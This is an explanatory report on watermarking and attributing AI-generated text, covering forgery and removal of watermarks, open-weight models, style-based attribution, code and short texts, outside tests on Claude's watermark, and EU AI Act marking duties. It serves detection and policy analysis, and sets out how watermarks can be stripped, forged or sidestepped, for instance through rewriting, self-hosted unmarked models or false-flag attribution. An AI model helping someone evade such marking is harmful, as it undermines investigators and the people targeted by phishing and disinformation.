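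Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, found no existing marking method that was both hard to remove and hard to forge. If a watermark survives heavy editing, someone can turn a harmless marked text into a malicious one that still seems to come from the AI company. A digital signature prevents this because any change to the text invalidates the signature, but anyone can delete it. Puccetti also found that combining watermarks and signatures doesn't fully solve the problem.

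With an open-weight model, an attacker who wants to mislead investigators doesn't need to forge a watermark. A Russian group could run a watermarked copy of Qwen, and its text would carry a genuine Qwen watermark that an analyst could mistake for evidence of Chinese involvement.

### AI, model or person

A watermark helps differently with three questions defenders might ask: whether AI wrote a text, which model wrote it, and who was using that model.

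| Question | Watermark from a closed model | Watermark shared by every copy of an open-weight model | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI write it? | Probably, if the detector finds the watermark | Probably, if the detector finds the watermark | Sometimes a reasonable guess |
| Which model? | Usually the developer, and perhaps the model | At best, the original model behind the copy | A weak guess |
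| Who used it? | Unknown, but the developer may have logs | Unknown, and the developer has no logs of private use | Unknown |

A missing watermark proves little, because a person may have written the text, an unmarked model may have generated it, or someone may have rewritten a marked model's output. A positive result also has limits. Anthropic says its detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and many honest people use Claude to write emails, so a filter that blocked every watermarked message would mostly block harmless ones.

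The second question could become harder to answer if developers train models on each other's output. Distillation can pass a watermark from one model to another, and some researchers have used it to put watermarks into a model's weights. A Chinese model trained on enough of Claude's recent answers might therefore pick up some of Claude's watermark. This may not happen often by accident, though, because the distillation experiments were designed to transfer the pattern.

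If Anthropic found Claude's watermark in a phishing email, it could search its own records for the customer who generated the text, if it still had them. The watermark contains no information about the customer. An open-weight developer that found its watermark would usually have no such records to search, because the text could have come from any host or private computer.

Hosts could improve on this by adding a watermark with their own key. If an attacker used a hosted model, the watermark would identify the company that ran it. That company might have an account name or payment record even if it had deleted the prompts. A host could also give each customer a separate key. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) studies such schemes.

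In theory, a developer could likewise mark every downloaded copy differently. But people share copies, and checking so many keys creates false matches. With the threshold from the email example, testing one unmarked text against three million keys, about the number of monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b, would produce around 33 matches by chance. The developer could raise the threshold, but would then need longer texts.

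### Recognising a model by its style

Investigators can also look for patterns typical of a model's writing, which requires nothing from its developer. Detection companies such as Pangram partly rely on this method. Anthropic mentions that AI models overuse the word "quietly" and often use the construction "not X but Y."

These habits are much weaker evidence than a watermark. People use the same phrases, and more people may adopt them as they read more AI-generated text. A user can ask for a different style, and a new version of a model may have different habits. The owner of a green-list detector can calculate how often chance alone would produce a given score, but the error rate for style has to come from tests on sample texts, which may not resemble the text in question.

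Puccetti reports that methods developed to identify human authors have consistently performed poorly on AI-generated text. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) judged that methods for detecting AI text without a watermark were not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements. Identifying which model wrote a text is harder than detecting that AI wrote it, especially when several models were trained on the same data or on each other's outputs.

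Style may still help investigators group articles that seem to come from one operation, and they can then check the grouping against domain registrations or shared servers. Obvious mistakes are better evidence. CopyCop's articles, for example, included text the model had generated about its own task.

### Short texts and code

Many of the texts hackers ask a model to write are short and contain few choices in which to hide a pattern. In the 200-token email, 65% of the tokens were green. A 30-token text message with the same share of green tokens would have a *z* of only 1.64.

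Code is hard to watermark even when it's long, because the model often has only one correct way to continue. If it has to write the name of a Windows command, choosing a different name to fit the watermark would break the program. Factual text has the same problem. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica".

Suppose a 200-token script has only 40 places where the model has a real choice of token, and it picks a green one in 26 of them (65%). About 80 of the other 160 tokens will be green by chance. The total is 106, which gives a *z* of 0.85, too low to indicate a watermark. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) proposes a watermark for code that uses only the places with a real choice. Counting just those 40 tokens raises *z* to 1.90, which is still far too low. A script with the same proportion of choices would need about 1,000 tokens to reach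 4.24.

Comments and names in code leave the most room for a watermark, but finished malware often doesn't contain them. When malware calls a model while running, defenders can usually learn more from the prompts in the file than from any watermark.

### Which developers use watermarks

Several companies that release open-weight models also watermark some of their other products. Google uses SynthID in Gemini. According to InfoQ, OpenAI puts SynthID watermarks and signed metadata in images, and Meta also attaches metadata to AI-generated media. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported in November that OpenAI had developed a text watermark but not deployed it, because it was worried about tampering and about stigmatising non-native English speakers.

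OpenAI has since signed the EU's code of practice, which commits it to marking text. So have Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, all of which have released open-weight models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu were not on the European Commission's list of signatories on 18 November 2026. The list doesn't show whether any company's downloadable weights contain a watermark. No major open-weight developer is publicly known to build a text watermark into its released weights, but there is little public information about this.

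Outsiders can't easily check whether a model's output is watermarked. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key by asking the model to choose between words in many contexts and looking for a pattern. Ten versions of a published test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says that model is watermarked. Desyatirikov showed on an open model that a small difference in how a company programs the watermark can keep the test from detecting it.

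A redesigned test did find a large shift in Fable's choices, of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that were not watermarked at the time. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across contexts, which broke the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. A Qwen model with no watermark also showed a shift about as large as Fable's. After Anthropic began watermarking the other two Claude models, one of them developed a similar shift without refusing any requests. This makes a watermark the most likely explanation but doesn't prove it. In practice, defenders need the developer's key or detector to confirm a watermark.

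Access to detectors is limited. Anthropic's text detector was still in private preview in early December 2026, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Regulators, police, journalists and independent researchers can apply for access, as can some companies that need to check their own Claude output. Commercial threat intelligence firms aren't listed, although some might qualify as researchers.

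### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that AI made it. The marking must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December under an extension the EU adopted in June, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Breaking the rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

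The EU duty to mark AI output applies to AI systems, such as chatbots, but not to the models inside them. If DeepSeek offers a chatbot in the EU, it has to mark the chatbot's output. So does a European company that builds its own chatbot on DeepSeek's weights. The law firm William Fry notes that releasing a system under an open-source licence doesn't exempt it. But a developer that only publishes weights has no such duty, though another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says model developers are encouraged to add markings.

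An early draft of the code of practice went further, suggesting that developers of open-weight models build markings into the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. A second draft in March 2026 eased the demands on model developers, and the final version, published in June, says only that they are "encouraged" to watermark at the model level. The durability experiments partly support this caution, because a strict requirement would have forced developers to use methods that ordinary fine-tuning can undo. The softer wording also means that the law does little about self-hosted models, since a criminal running one privately will ignore it.

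The code is voluntary, but the law binds companies whether or not they sign the code. Signatories have to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, the length of the email in the example. The Commission's separate guidelines, adopted on 20 July 2026, exempt source code, translations and short outputs such as captions, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. These exemptions make technical sense, but they cover much of what a hacker might want from a model, including malware and translated phishing emails. Companies can choose to watermark exempt outputs too, as Anthropic does with Claude's translations.

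The European Commission's code also allows companies to keep a record of their models' output and compare suspicious texts with it. This could work better than a watermark for text, since a company could look for a close match even for a short message. But these records are optional, and the code explicitly creates no general commitment to keep prompts. A host can therefore follow the code by watermarking its output without recording who requested it.
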